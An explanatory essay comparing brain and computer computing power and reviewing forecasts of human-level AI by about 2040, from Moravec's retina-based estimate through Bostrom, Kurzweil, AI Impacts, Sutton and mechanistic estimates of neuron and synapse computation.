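# Forecasts of human-level AI by about 2040 from computing power, and the objection that electronic hardware is not like the brain

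## How brains and computers differ as computing devices

Since the 1970s, some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by comparing the computing power of machines with that of the human brain. Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do. The best-known forecast came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He estimated the brain's computing power, extended the trend in computer prices, and in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) expected "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being" by 2040. This goes somewhat beyond human-level AI, because the machine must also move freely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same kind of figures in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.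 Some critics think a machine would also have to reproduce the brain's fine structure, which is much harder than matching its power. Others think electronic circuits are so much faster than nerve cells, and their memory so exact, that a machine could become intelligent without matching the brain in any respect.

On the *power-matching view*, human-level AI needs about as much computing power as the brain but not the brain's structure, so the price of computing determines the date, which comes out at about 2040. On the *complexity-matching view*, human-level AI needs to closely match the brain's detailed structure and processes. Cheap computing is then not enough, and the date moves later, to whenever neuroscientists can supply the detail. The most literal version of this approach is *whole brain emulation*, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain from a scan of its structure.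 On the *different-hardware view*, electronic speed and exact memory allow other routes to intelligence, so nobody needs to match the brain at all. Estimates based on the brain then give either no date or only a late one, by which imitating the brain ought to work if nothing else has worked sooner.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains about 10^11 (a hundred billion) neurons, the nerve cells that carry its signals. Many estimates about the brain are accurate only to within one or two *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten.

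A neuron collects signals from other neurons. When their combined effect passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down an output fibre called the axon, whose branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. There the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A typical neuron has thousands of synapses, and the whole brain has 10^14 to 10^15. Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes how strong they are. Most neuroscientists think these changes are the main way the brain stores what it learns.

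Neurons are slow by electronic standards. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 spikes a second and the maximum speed of signals along axons at 120 metres a second. The average rate across the whole brain is closer to one spike a second, and many of the thin axons inside the brain carry signals at around a metre a second. Bostrom adds that anything the brain does in under a second cannot use much more than a hundred steps in sequence. The brain therefore has a low *serial speed*, the number of steps it can take in a second when each depends on the one before, and its power comes from billions of neurons working at once.

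In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, treated a neuron's spike as an all-or-none event, comparable to a binary digit. He called this a working hypothesis and knew that it left out some continuous processes. Below its threshold, a neuron responds to stimulation in continuously varying amounts, and some of the body's control loops run partly through the chemistry of the blood. But he also pointed out that a vacuum tube, the switch in the computers of his day, is a continuously varying device too, which engineers operate in its all-or-none range. Much of the later argument over *wetware*, the living tissue of the brain considered as a computing device, is about how much of that continuous chemistry computes and how much only keeps the cell alive.

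### Processors, clocks and memory

A computer chip consists mainly of transistors, microscopic switches whose on and off states represent the binary digits 1 and 0. A processor is a set of circuits, built from transistors, that carries out instructions. A clock signal synchronizes the circuits, and the clock rate is the number of ticks per second, with one gigahertz equal to a billion. In one tick a circuit completes a small step, such as part of a multiplication, and any step that needs the result has to wait for it.

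Digital circuits can also gain precision with little extra hardware. An analogue machine represents a number by a physical quantity such as a current, which random fluctuations always disturb a little. Von Neumann estimated in 1948 that an analogue machine could easily be accurate to one part in a thousand but could not reach one part in a million. A digital machine gets another decimal place by adding another digit, and going from ten digits to eleven enlarges the machine by only 10 percent. Digital storage is also *exact memory*, meaning that it returns exactly what went in and anyone can copy the contents without loss.

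An ordinary computer's main processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly. The chips that run AI systems are parallel, meaning that their many arithmetic circuits do the same kind of calculation on different numbers at the same time. Rubin, the AI chip that NVIDIA sells in 2026, has 336 billion transistors and 224 processors working side by side, according to the company. Parallel hardware helps only when the work can be divided well among the processors. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson and others, Moravec recalled trying in 1992 to fit a robot's mapping program onto a machine with 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen ways, but because of delays in passing data between the processors, he never got more than about twice the speed of the single workstation on his desk.

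NVIDIA's Rubin chip keeps its data in stacks of memory chips beside the two pieces of silicon that calculate, so data has to move back and forth between them. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of this memory and a transfer rate of 19.2 terabytes a second, so the chip needs about 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. A brain has no separate memory of this kind, because each synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it to passing signals.

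How much a brain stores is very uncertain. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the *Peer Commentary*, allowed one byte (eight bits) for each synapse, which makes 10^14 bytes. Bostrom cites an estimate of about a billion bits for an adult, nearly six orders of magnitude less. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is the brain's storage capacity and the second is how much a person has actually stored.

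The chip's clock rate and power draw in the table below come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), which describes two standard power settings. The brain's 20 watts is the usual textbook figure.

| | Human brain | Rubin AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Number of elements | about 10^11 neurons, with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 3.4 × 10^11 transistors |
| Switching rate | at most about 200 spikes a second per neuron | 2.38 billion clock ticks a second |
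| Signal speed | at most 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second over optical links between chips; slower in the chip's own wires |
| Power draw | about 20 watts | up to 1,800 or 2,300 watts, depending on the setting |
| Where memory sits | in the synapses, where the signals pass | in stacks beside the arithmetic circuits |

The elements in the first row are not equivalent. A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, while a transistor is just a switch, and multiplying two numbers takes many transistors. The transistor count also excludes the memory stacks, which hold 2.3 trillion bits and need a cell for each bit.

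### Operations per second

Forecasters compare brains and machines in operations per second. Moravec counted computer instructions, which his 1999 article explains are very basic tasks, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result at a given place in memory. He gave speeds in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), so the 100 million MIPS he assigned to the brain is 10^14 operations per second. Later writers mostly count FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Carlsmith (2020), for example, uses FLOP per second in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Chip makers use teraFLOP (10^12 operations), petaFLOP (10^15) and exaFLOP (10^18).

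An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, but the difference matters little for estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The length of the numbers can matter a good deal. According to NVIDIA, its Rubin chip performs 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, 4 × 10^15 on 16-bit numbers and 3.3 × 10^13 on 64-bit numbers, a thousandfold range. AI programs can use the short formats, but most simulations in physics and chemistry need longer ones.

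Such ratings are also upper limits. For *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), Zand, Nguyen and Runesha ran a range of programs on two chips of the generation before Rubin, the B200 and the newer B300. On one image-recognition network, the B300 drew only 36 percent of its rated power and ran 5.6 times slower than the B200. The researchers concluded that it was idle between many small pieces of work. On another network, made up of a few very large calculations, both chips drew about 95 percent or more of their rated power, and the B300 was a fifth faster.

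Sandberg also wrote in the 1998 *Peer Commentary* that a machine's MIPS figure depends heavily on the test program and the machine's design, and may convey little when the two systems compared are very different. He accepted the measure because he had nothing better and the estimates were rough anyway. Moravec replied that the standard test suites he used generally agreed to within a factor of two. That answers the objection for computers but not for the brain, because nobody can run a test suite on a brain.

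A brain does not execute instructions, so a figure for its power in operations per second means how fast a computer would have to run to do the same job. One way to estimate this speed is to count events in the tissue, such as spikes arriving at synapses, and allow about one operation for each. Another is to take a piece of nervous tissue whose function is well understood and work out how much computing a program needs to perform that function. Moravec preferred the second method. In his reply to Sandberg, he argued that how a system is organized can make a huge difference to how much useful computation it gets from a given amount of switching.

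Some of Moravec's colleagues doubted that computing power was the obstacle. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the computers of the 1970s, which ran at about 1 MIPS, were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that only the theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

### Artificial neural networks, and the cost of running and training them

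Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a separate number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (for instance, "if the sum is negative, output zero") and passes the result on. The weights, with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's *parameters*. They start as random numbers. A training program then shows the network many examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

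A parameter, like a synapse, sets how strongly one unit affects another, and learning consists largely of changing these strengths. Parameters can also be stored at rather low precision. Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, calculate that at about three bits per parameter they would fit into the memory of four Rubin chips. A brain has somewhere between 36 and 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters.

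Synapses and parameters differ as much as they resemble each other. A synapse is a physical object in one place and works only on the signals that arrive there. A parameter is a stored number. The chip fetches it when a calculation uses it, sends it through circuits that handle a different parameter a moment later, and may use it again for every word of a text. Synapses keep changing while the brain works, some within seconds, whereas the parameters of most AI systems stay fixed after training. Synapses also respond to the timing of spikes and to the chemistry around them, and the standard artificial unit has no counterpart to either response.

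Training an AI system and running it take very different amounts of computation. *Running computation* is the number of operations per second a finished system needs to work. *Training computation* is the total number of operations used to produce the system by learning. For example, a hypothetical language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce each token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word on average. That is about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so at 50 tokens per second its running computation is about 10^13 operations per second.

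Suppose the model's makers trained it on ten trillion tokens of text. Each token takes about three times as many operations in training as in use, because after each prediction the training program works back through the network to calculate how every parameter should change. That is 6 × 10^11 operations for each of 10^13 tokens, or 6 × 10^24 in total. A machine just powerful enough to run the model would need about 19,000 years to train it. By NVIDIA's specification, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips can perform 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which would finish the training in about ten hours. In practice it would take longer, since no real training run keeps every chip at its rated speed.

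Many of the largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so they need less computation to run than their size suggests. Such savings are part of *algorithmic progress*, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. This progress reduces the computation needed for training as well as for running models, and it continues whether or not chips improve. Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second for the brain estimates how powerful a machine could do the brain's work once someone had the right program. It does not include the computation needed to find that program.

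## The forecast of 2040 from the computing power of the brain

Moravec based his figure of 10^14 operations per second for the brain on the retina, a small piece of nervous tissue at the back of the eye. By the 1990s robot builders had written programs that do a similar job, so he could compare the retina with these programs and scale up to the whole brain.

### From the retina to the whole brain

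In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec describes the retina as a patch of tissue about two centimetres across and half a millimetre thick. Most of it senses light. A layer a tenth of a millimetre thick then processes the image, detecting motion and edges (boundaries between light and dark) in about a million small regions. Each region has its own fibre in the optic nerve and makes about ten detections a second. From long experience with robot vision, Moravec knew that efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina's work therefore comes to:

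10^6 regions × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The processing layer weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second. A year earlier, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he had compared volumes instead of weights. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS without rounding.

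Moravec's inputs are rough. If he had weighed the full thickness of the retina instead of only the processing layer, the tissue would have been about five times heavier, and his estimate of the brain's computing power would have dropped to about 15 million MIPS. That would hardly change the forecast, because a factor of five is little more than two doublings of computing power.

Dividing 10^14 instructions per second by the brain's 10^11 neurons leaves 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole. *Ripples and Puddles* presents this level of detail as a compromise. Copying the brain neuron by neuron requires good models of neurons, a wiring diagram and a great deal of computing power, but it does not require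 working out how the brain does things such as detecting edges. Reproducing the brain's functions in larger units requires less computing power, but the right programs are much harder to find.

The method's great advantage is that it starts from what the tissue achieves, whatever happens inside the cells. In the published commentary on the 1998 paper, Paul Hughes objected that neurons contain elaborate networks of microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes. If these take part in the brain's computing, he wrote, Moravec's figure is at least 100 times too low. Moravec answered that a 1,000-MIPS computer can match the retina's known output, which already includes the contribution of every mechanism in its cells, including any computing by microtubules. This is a good reply to most claims about hidden complexity in neurons, but it depends on the assumption that the rest of the brain gets about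 as much computing out of its cells as the retina does.

A little evidence supports that assumption. In a 2005 postscript to his paper, Bostrom reported that a similar comparison, using the early stages of hearing, had also given about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. But both tissues process raw signals from the senses, so their agreement is weak evidence about the parts of the brain that plan and reason.

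### Chess machines and insect-like robots

Moravec also tested his figure against chess. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which used specialized chips to examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to the "strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of one thirtieth, in which case the retina estimate implied a close match, as happened.

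This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were equivalent to 10^16 operations per second, the fraction would be about one three-thousandth, which is no less plausible. The history of computer chess is better evidence. By Moravec's account, programs improved from very poor play in the 1950s to world-champion level through a few good ideas, better scoring of positions and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine.

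Moravec also compared robots with insects. At 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, a housefly's 100,000 neurons are equivalent to 100 MIPS, about the power of the best research robots of the mid-1990s. Moravec thought that these robots did behave like insects. An ant gets lost when its scent trail breaks, much as a factory robot that steers by bar codes gets lost when someone moves one. The likeness is only suggestive, since Moravec did not put robots and insects through the same tests.

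Moravec relied more on the history of AI. Many veteran researchers thought human-level AI was centuries away, since fifty years of work had barely produced the abilities of an insect. Moravec replied that researchers had worked with the same computing power for thirty of those years. Computers got much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI groups multiplied and their budgets shrank, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Then the power available to each program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same period, programs learned to read text and recognize speech, and a self-driving vehicle from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States, steering itself more than 95 percent of the way. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty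 years. Computing power thus explains why AI stagnated for so long and then suddenly recovered, and this is probably the most persuasive part of Moravec's case.

Moravec expected robot programs to learn most of their content from examples, as programs for reading and speech had come to do, so people would not have to write all the software by hand. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the learning, and the makers would copy the results into every machine. Moravec did not estimate how much computation this training would take. Ajeya Cotra later based a forecast on such an estimate.

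### Working out the date

In 1999 Moravec wrote that a typical personal computer would have to become at least a million times more powerful to perform like a human brain. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. By his account, the computing power available at a given price had doubled every two years before 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s.

However, the "millionfold" gap does not fit his other figures. In the same article, he rated Apple's new laptop at more than 500 MIPS and high-end desktop machines at 1,000 MIPS. The brain's 100 million MIPS is only 100,000 to 200,000 times as much, which is 17 or 18 doublings. A millionfold gap would be right for a 100-MIPS machine, but personal computers had passed that level by 1997. The table gives the year each gap would close, counting from 1999.

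| Doubling time | Millionfold gap | Gap of 100,000 to 200,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2019 | 2016–2017 |
| 18 months | 2029 | 2024–2025 |
| 24 months | 2039 | 2032–2034 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by up to twenty years, far more than the exact size of the gap does. Moravec wrote that the gap would take 30 or 40 years to close "at the present pace", but at the pace he reported for the 1990s it would take 20. His estimates match the slower doubling times of earlier decades, and he gave no reason for using those instead.

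In the 1998 paper Moravec was more optimistic and expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. The largest supercomputers could already do a few million MIPS, and he thought their successors would exceed the brain's computing power within about a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that much on one artificial person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000. Going from $20 million to $1,000 takes another 14 doublings of computing power per dollar, so this condition delays the forecast by at least 14 years.

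Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, thought the condition far too strict. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, several hundred times less than its work could be worth. She expected someone to build human-level AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, because a machine that did the work of a $50-an-hour employee and lasted three years would be worth that much. Her threshold is a thousand times higher than Moravec's and brings the date forward by a bit more than a decade. She calculated that by 2015 the computing power in Moravec's estimate for the brain cost about $3 an hour. If he was right about the brain, and if hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

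Moravec himself did not expect a robot to be intelligent as soon as its computer was fast enough. In *Rise of the Robots* he laid out four generations of robots:

- The first, with the 5,000 MIPS of a lizard, would arrive by about 2010 and do simple chores, but only in situations that its programs covered.
- The second, with the 100,000 MIPS of a mouse, would learn from reward and punishment.
- The third, with the 5 million MIPS of a monkey, would rehearse its actions in a simulated world, which thousands of programmers would have to build.
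- The fourth, with 100 million MIPS, would be able to reason abstractly.

Sales of each generation of robots, starting with small robot vacuum cleaners, would pay for developing the next. In a reply to a commentator, Moravec described the plan as four decades of robot evolution, or about ten years per generation.

This explains how Moravec could expect cheap hardware in the 2020s but robots with human intelligence only by 2040. He allowed the extra years for the software and the businesses that would pay for it, which was a judgement and did not follow from the trend in computing power. Computing power has to grow 20,000-fold from the first generation to the fourth, which would take 14 years at one doubling a year, but he allowed 30. He was not firmly committed to 2040 either, since in another 1998 reply he wrote of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". He was clearer that it would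 count against him if robots still lacked skills once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s, when, as he later recalled, he counted switching events in the brain and arrived at roughly 10^12 operations per second. For his 1988 book he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. His later essay *The Universal Robot* repeats this figure and equates it to the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose to 10^14. He still expected cheap hardware around 2030, because computer prices had begun to fall faster.

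In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) calculated that if the trend in prices continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Some later critics have treated the book as a failed prediction of human-level AI by 2010, but that date was for hardware. Moravec also wrote of "human equivalence" in forty years, which means 2028, though the calculation behind that date is again about the power of a personal computer. He allowed longer for the robots themselves. Kirkus Reviews quoted the book's opening forecast that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", which means by 2038, close to the date he gave in 1999. His forecast of a general-purpose robot for the home within ten years failed badly.

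### Other forecasts

Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which comes to about 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true figure might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. He started from the fastest supercomputer of 1997 and assumed that computing power would double every 12 to 18 months. He therefore expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might then have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines.

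For the software, Bostrom proposed to copy the brain's learning rules and initial structure, and then let the machine learn from experience, as a child does. Experiments had shown that one part of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can often take over the work of another. When experimenters routed the visual nerves of newborn ferrets to the hearing area, for instance, that area became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom inferred that evolution had not built a separate, complicated design into each area, so engineers might need to learn fairly little from neuroscience. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012. This was the basis of his case for superhuman AI in the first third of the century. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to present the case in favour, and that he put the probability by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

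The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave a higher figure for the brain and an earlier date for AI. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010 and $1,000 computers between 2020 and 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his next book (2005), he settled on 10^16 operations per second for reproducing what each region of the brain does and 10^19 for simulating every neuron and connection in detail.

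Kurzweil's estimate and Bostrom's upper bound assume that neurons signal 100 or 200 times a second, which is near their peak rate. At the average rate of about once a second, Kurzweil's 2001 calculation gives 10^14, the same as Moravec's estimate, and Bostrom's gives 2.5 × 10^15. Much of the disagreement between these estimates therefore comes from the assumed signaling rate.

Kurzweil argued that such disagreements hardly matter, since an error of several orders of magnitude moves the date by only a few years. That is true if computing power doubles every year, as he believed it was doing. He also expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. A hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years if computing power doubles every year, but by about 13 years if it doubles every two years.

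Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. In an essay published by Edge, an online science magazine, he thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level by 2029, and he defines human-level AI as a machine that can match experts in every field at once, which no one person can do. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) notes that Kurzweil showed knowledge of the brain was growing quickly but did not work out how many years it would take to become sufficient, so the software might not be ready when the hardware is.

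AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) forecasts only human-level hardware, which it defines as a machine that does as many computations per second as a brain and costs no more to run than a person. The researchers estimated that the brain does between 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second, based on how fast it moves information. They assumed that a person costs $100 an hour, which over three years would pay for a $2.6 million computer. Comparing these figures with 2017 hardware prices, they estimated a 30 percent chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25 percent chance that it would come later.

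They also found that prices were falling more slowly than Moravec and Kurzweil had assumed. Over the long run the price of computing had fallen tenfold every four years, but by 2017 a tenfold fall was taking between 10 and 16 years, so computing power per dollar was doubling every three to five years. At that rate Moravec's 20 doublings would take at least 60 years, and a hundredfold error in the brain estimate would shift the forecast by 20 to 32 years.

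Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. His slides from the mid-2010s, *Creating Human-level AI*, gave a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 10 percent chance that it would never come. He called this an educated guess. He did not base it on an estimate of the brain's computing power, but the next slide is Moravec's 1998 graph of computing power per $1,000. Sutton cared about computing power because of the history of AI. In chess, Go, language and vision, researchers had first thought that human ideas were the key, but each time large-scale search or learning from large amounts of data had worked better. In 2025, after winning the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, he gave the same odds for 2030 and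 2040. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* links the odds to the falling price of computing and adds that Sutton does not expect language models to lead to full intelligence.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Hardware date | AI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 | robots with human intelligence common by 2038 |
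| Moravec, 1998–1999 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer in the 2020s | robot with human intellect by 2040 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | supercomputer between 2004 and 2024 | a case for superhuman AI by about 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 2001–2005 | 10^16 to 2 × 10^16 | supercomputer by 2010; $1,000 computer by 2020–2023 | 2029 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 75 percent chance by 2040 | none |
| Sutton, mid-2010s and 2025 | none | none | 25 percent by 2030; 50 percent by 2040 |

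### The objections of 1998

In the 1998 commentary, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina could represent the whole brain. The retina is highly optimized, with a very regular layout, and has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same space. Sandberg also preferred to compare neuron counts. The retina has about 10^8 neurons and the brain, by his count, 10^11 to 10^12, which makes the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as large, rather than 100,000 times. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, but this is a mistake, because a smaller ratio gives a smaller estimate for the brain, of 1 million to 10 million MIPS.

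Another of Sandberg's calculations gave a larger number. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns, groups of around 100 neurons that he treated as single units. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10^14 links. With 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. He defended volume as the better measure because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, with the same materials and energy. He could not tell whether his estimate was too high or too low. The retina might be denser in computation than most tissue because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin, which would make the estimate too high. Or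 the need for transparency might have made it less dense, which would make the estimate too low.

The economist Robin Hanson accepted the figure for the sake of argument and asked whether a lack of computing power was what held AI back. Moravec's examples of progress were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they saw that slow computers limited progress there, so Moravec had in effect drawn his trend from the problems most likely to benefit from faster computers. Those researchers had gone into fields where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with that.

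Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He believed that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other obstacles would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but he still thought computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions at the time. His answer is incomplete, but Hanson's objection is strongest if people have to enter the knowledge by hand. It has since lost some of its force because language models acquire knowledge by training on text, which takes a great deal of computation.

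Hanson also wondered why, if computing power determines the rate of progress, funders did not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same budget and much larger machines would have enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could finish the necessary trial and error in time. Hanson answered that the model left out the most important number, how many trials the work would take. Without that number, and if adding researchers did not make each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

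Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, thought that a machine needed the right structure as well as speed. He recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and had achieved little. He also did not think researchers could simply copy the brain's structure. They could simulate a few realistic neurons at a time, or many crude ones that did not do the same job. Many of the connections between parts of the brain were still unknown.

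Moravec answered that a mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a person's, and nobody expects a mouse to have human intelligence, however good its brain's structure. He estimated that AI researchers had been working with machines a hundred million times too weak. He argued that evolution had found the brain's structure by trial and error in small, useful steps, and that engineers could do the same while "occasionally peeking at the biological answers". The mouse example shows that too little computing power is enough to explain failure, but not that enough power brings success. Whales and dolphins suggest that it does not, since, as Bostrom noted, they have larger cortices than people but no human-level language or abstract understanding. He guessed that the difference might be due to something simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships.

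## The case that the brain's complexity must be matched closely

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second allows only 1,000 per second for each neuron. People who think the brain's complexity must be matched closely believe a neuron does far more than that. Each neuron has thousands of synapses with their own chemistry. Its dendrites, the branching fibres that hold most of the synapses, can produce their own electrical spikes, and molecules inside the cell keep changing how it responds. On this view, a machine that leaves out such details will think less well than a person, however fast it runs.

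The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain is the only known example of general intelligence.
2. The brain's abilities depend on details below the level of whole neurons, such as the chemistry of synapses and the electrical behaviour of dendrites.
3. A machine without those details will therefore fall short of human intelligence.

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed models of neurons, told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity and that there are good reasons for the complexity it has produced. Two other experts thought that evolution may instead have made people intelligent by rearranging simple parts, because the earliest neurons probably did something very simple and neurons in the human brain look much like those of simple animals.

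The worm *C. elegans* shows how hard it is to copy even a small nervous system. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle, since simulating 302 neurons takes little of it. The worm is evidence that a lack of knowledge can delay the copying of a brain for decades, but it does not show that a human-level machine needs more computing power than Moravec thought.

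### Functional and mechanistic estimates

The case that more computing power is needed depends on how people estimate what the brain does. Moravec's calculation from the retina is a *functional* estimate, which takes the computing power needed for a known task and scales it up. A *mechanistic* estimate adds up the computing power needed to model the signals in the brain's tissue. Carlsmith took both terms from Dario Amodei, who advised him and now runs Anthropic. Mechanistic estimates depend heavily on how much detail the model needs, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

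The table uses the example of a brain with 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, in which each neuron fires once a second on average. It shows how the total depends on what the computer has to do.

| What the computer does | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| One operation whenever a spike reaches a synapse | 10^14 × 1 | 10^14 |
| 100 operations whenever a spike reaches a synapse | 10^14 × 100 | 10^16 |
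| One operation at every synapse in every millisecond | 10^14 × 1,000 | 10^17 |
| 10 operations for each of 100 dendrite sections per neuron in every millisecond | 10^11 × 100 × 10 × 1,000 | 10^17 |
| A seven-layer artificial network in place of each neuron | 10^11 × 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

In the first row, a spike just adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving cell. The channels at a real synapse open and close over several milliseconds, which can affect when the receiving cell fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for this, and Carlsmith used 100 as a generous figure. The third row describes a simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, even though a spike arrives in only one of those thousand steps.

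Dendrites raise the total if each section combines its inputs in its own way before passing them on. Amodei argued that they should add little computation because dendrites branch like a tree, so there cannot be more sections than inputs. Suppose that adding up a neuron's 1,000 inputs and applying one simple rule to the result takes 1,010 operations. Dividing the inputs among ten sections, each with its own rule, raises the number only to 1,120, and such a tree could multiply it by at most about 11. But this holds only if the computer processes every input at every step. If it works on a synapse only when a spike arrives, the dendrites account for most of the computation, which is why the figure in the fourth row is a thousand times the figure in the first.

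Carlsmith's own range for the synapses is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. It assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each, and 1 to 100 operations per spike. He got the same range for working out when each neuron fires, with the low end based on the simple rule used in most AI networks and the high end on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. Learning might only double the computation needed, as it roughly does in artificial networks. More than half of the cortex's energy goes on ordinary signalling, which also suggests that learning does not account for most of the computation.

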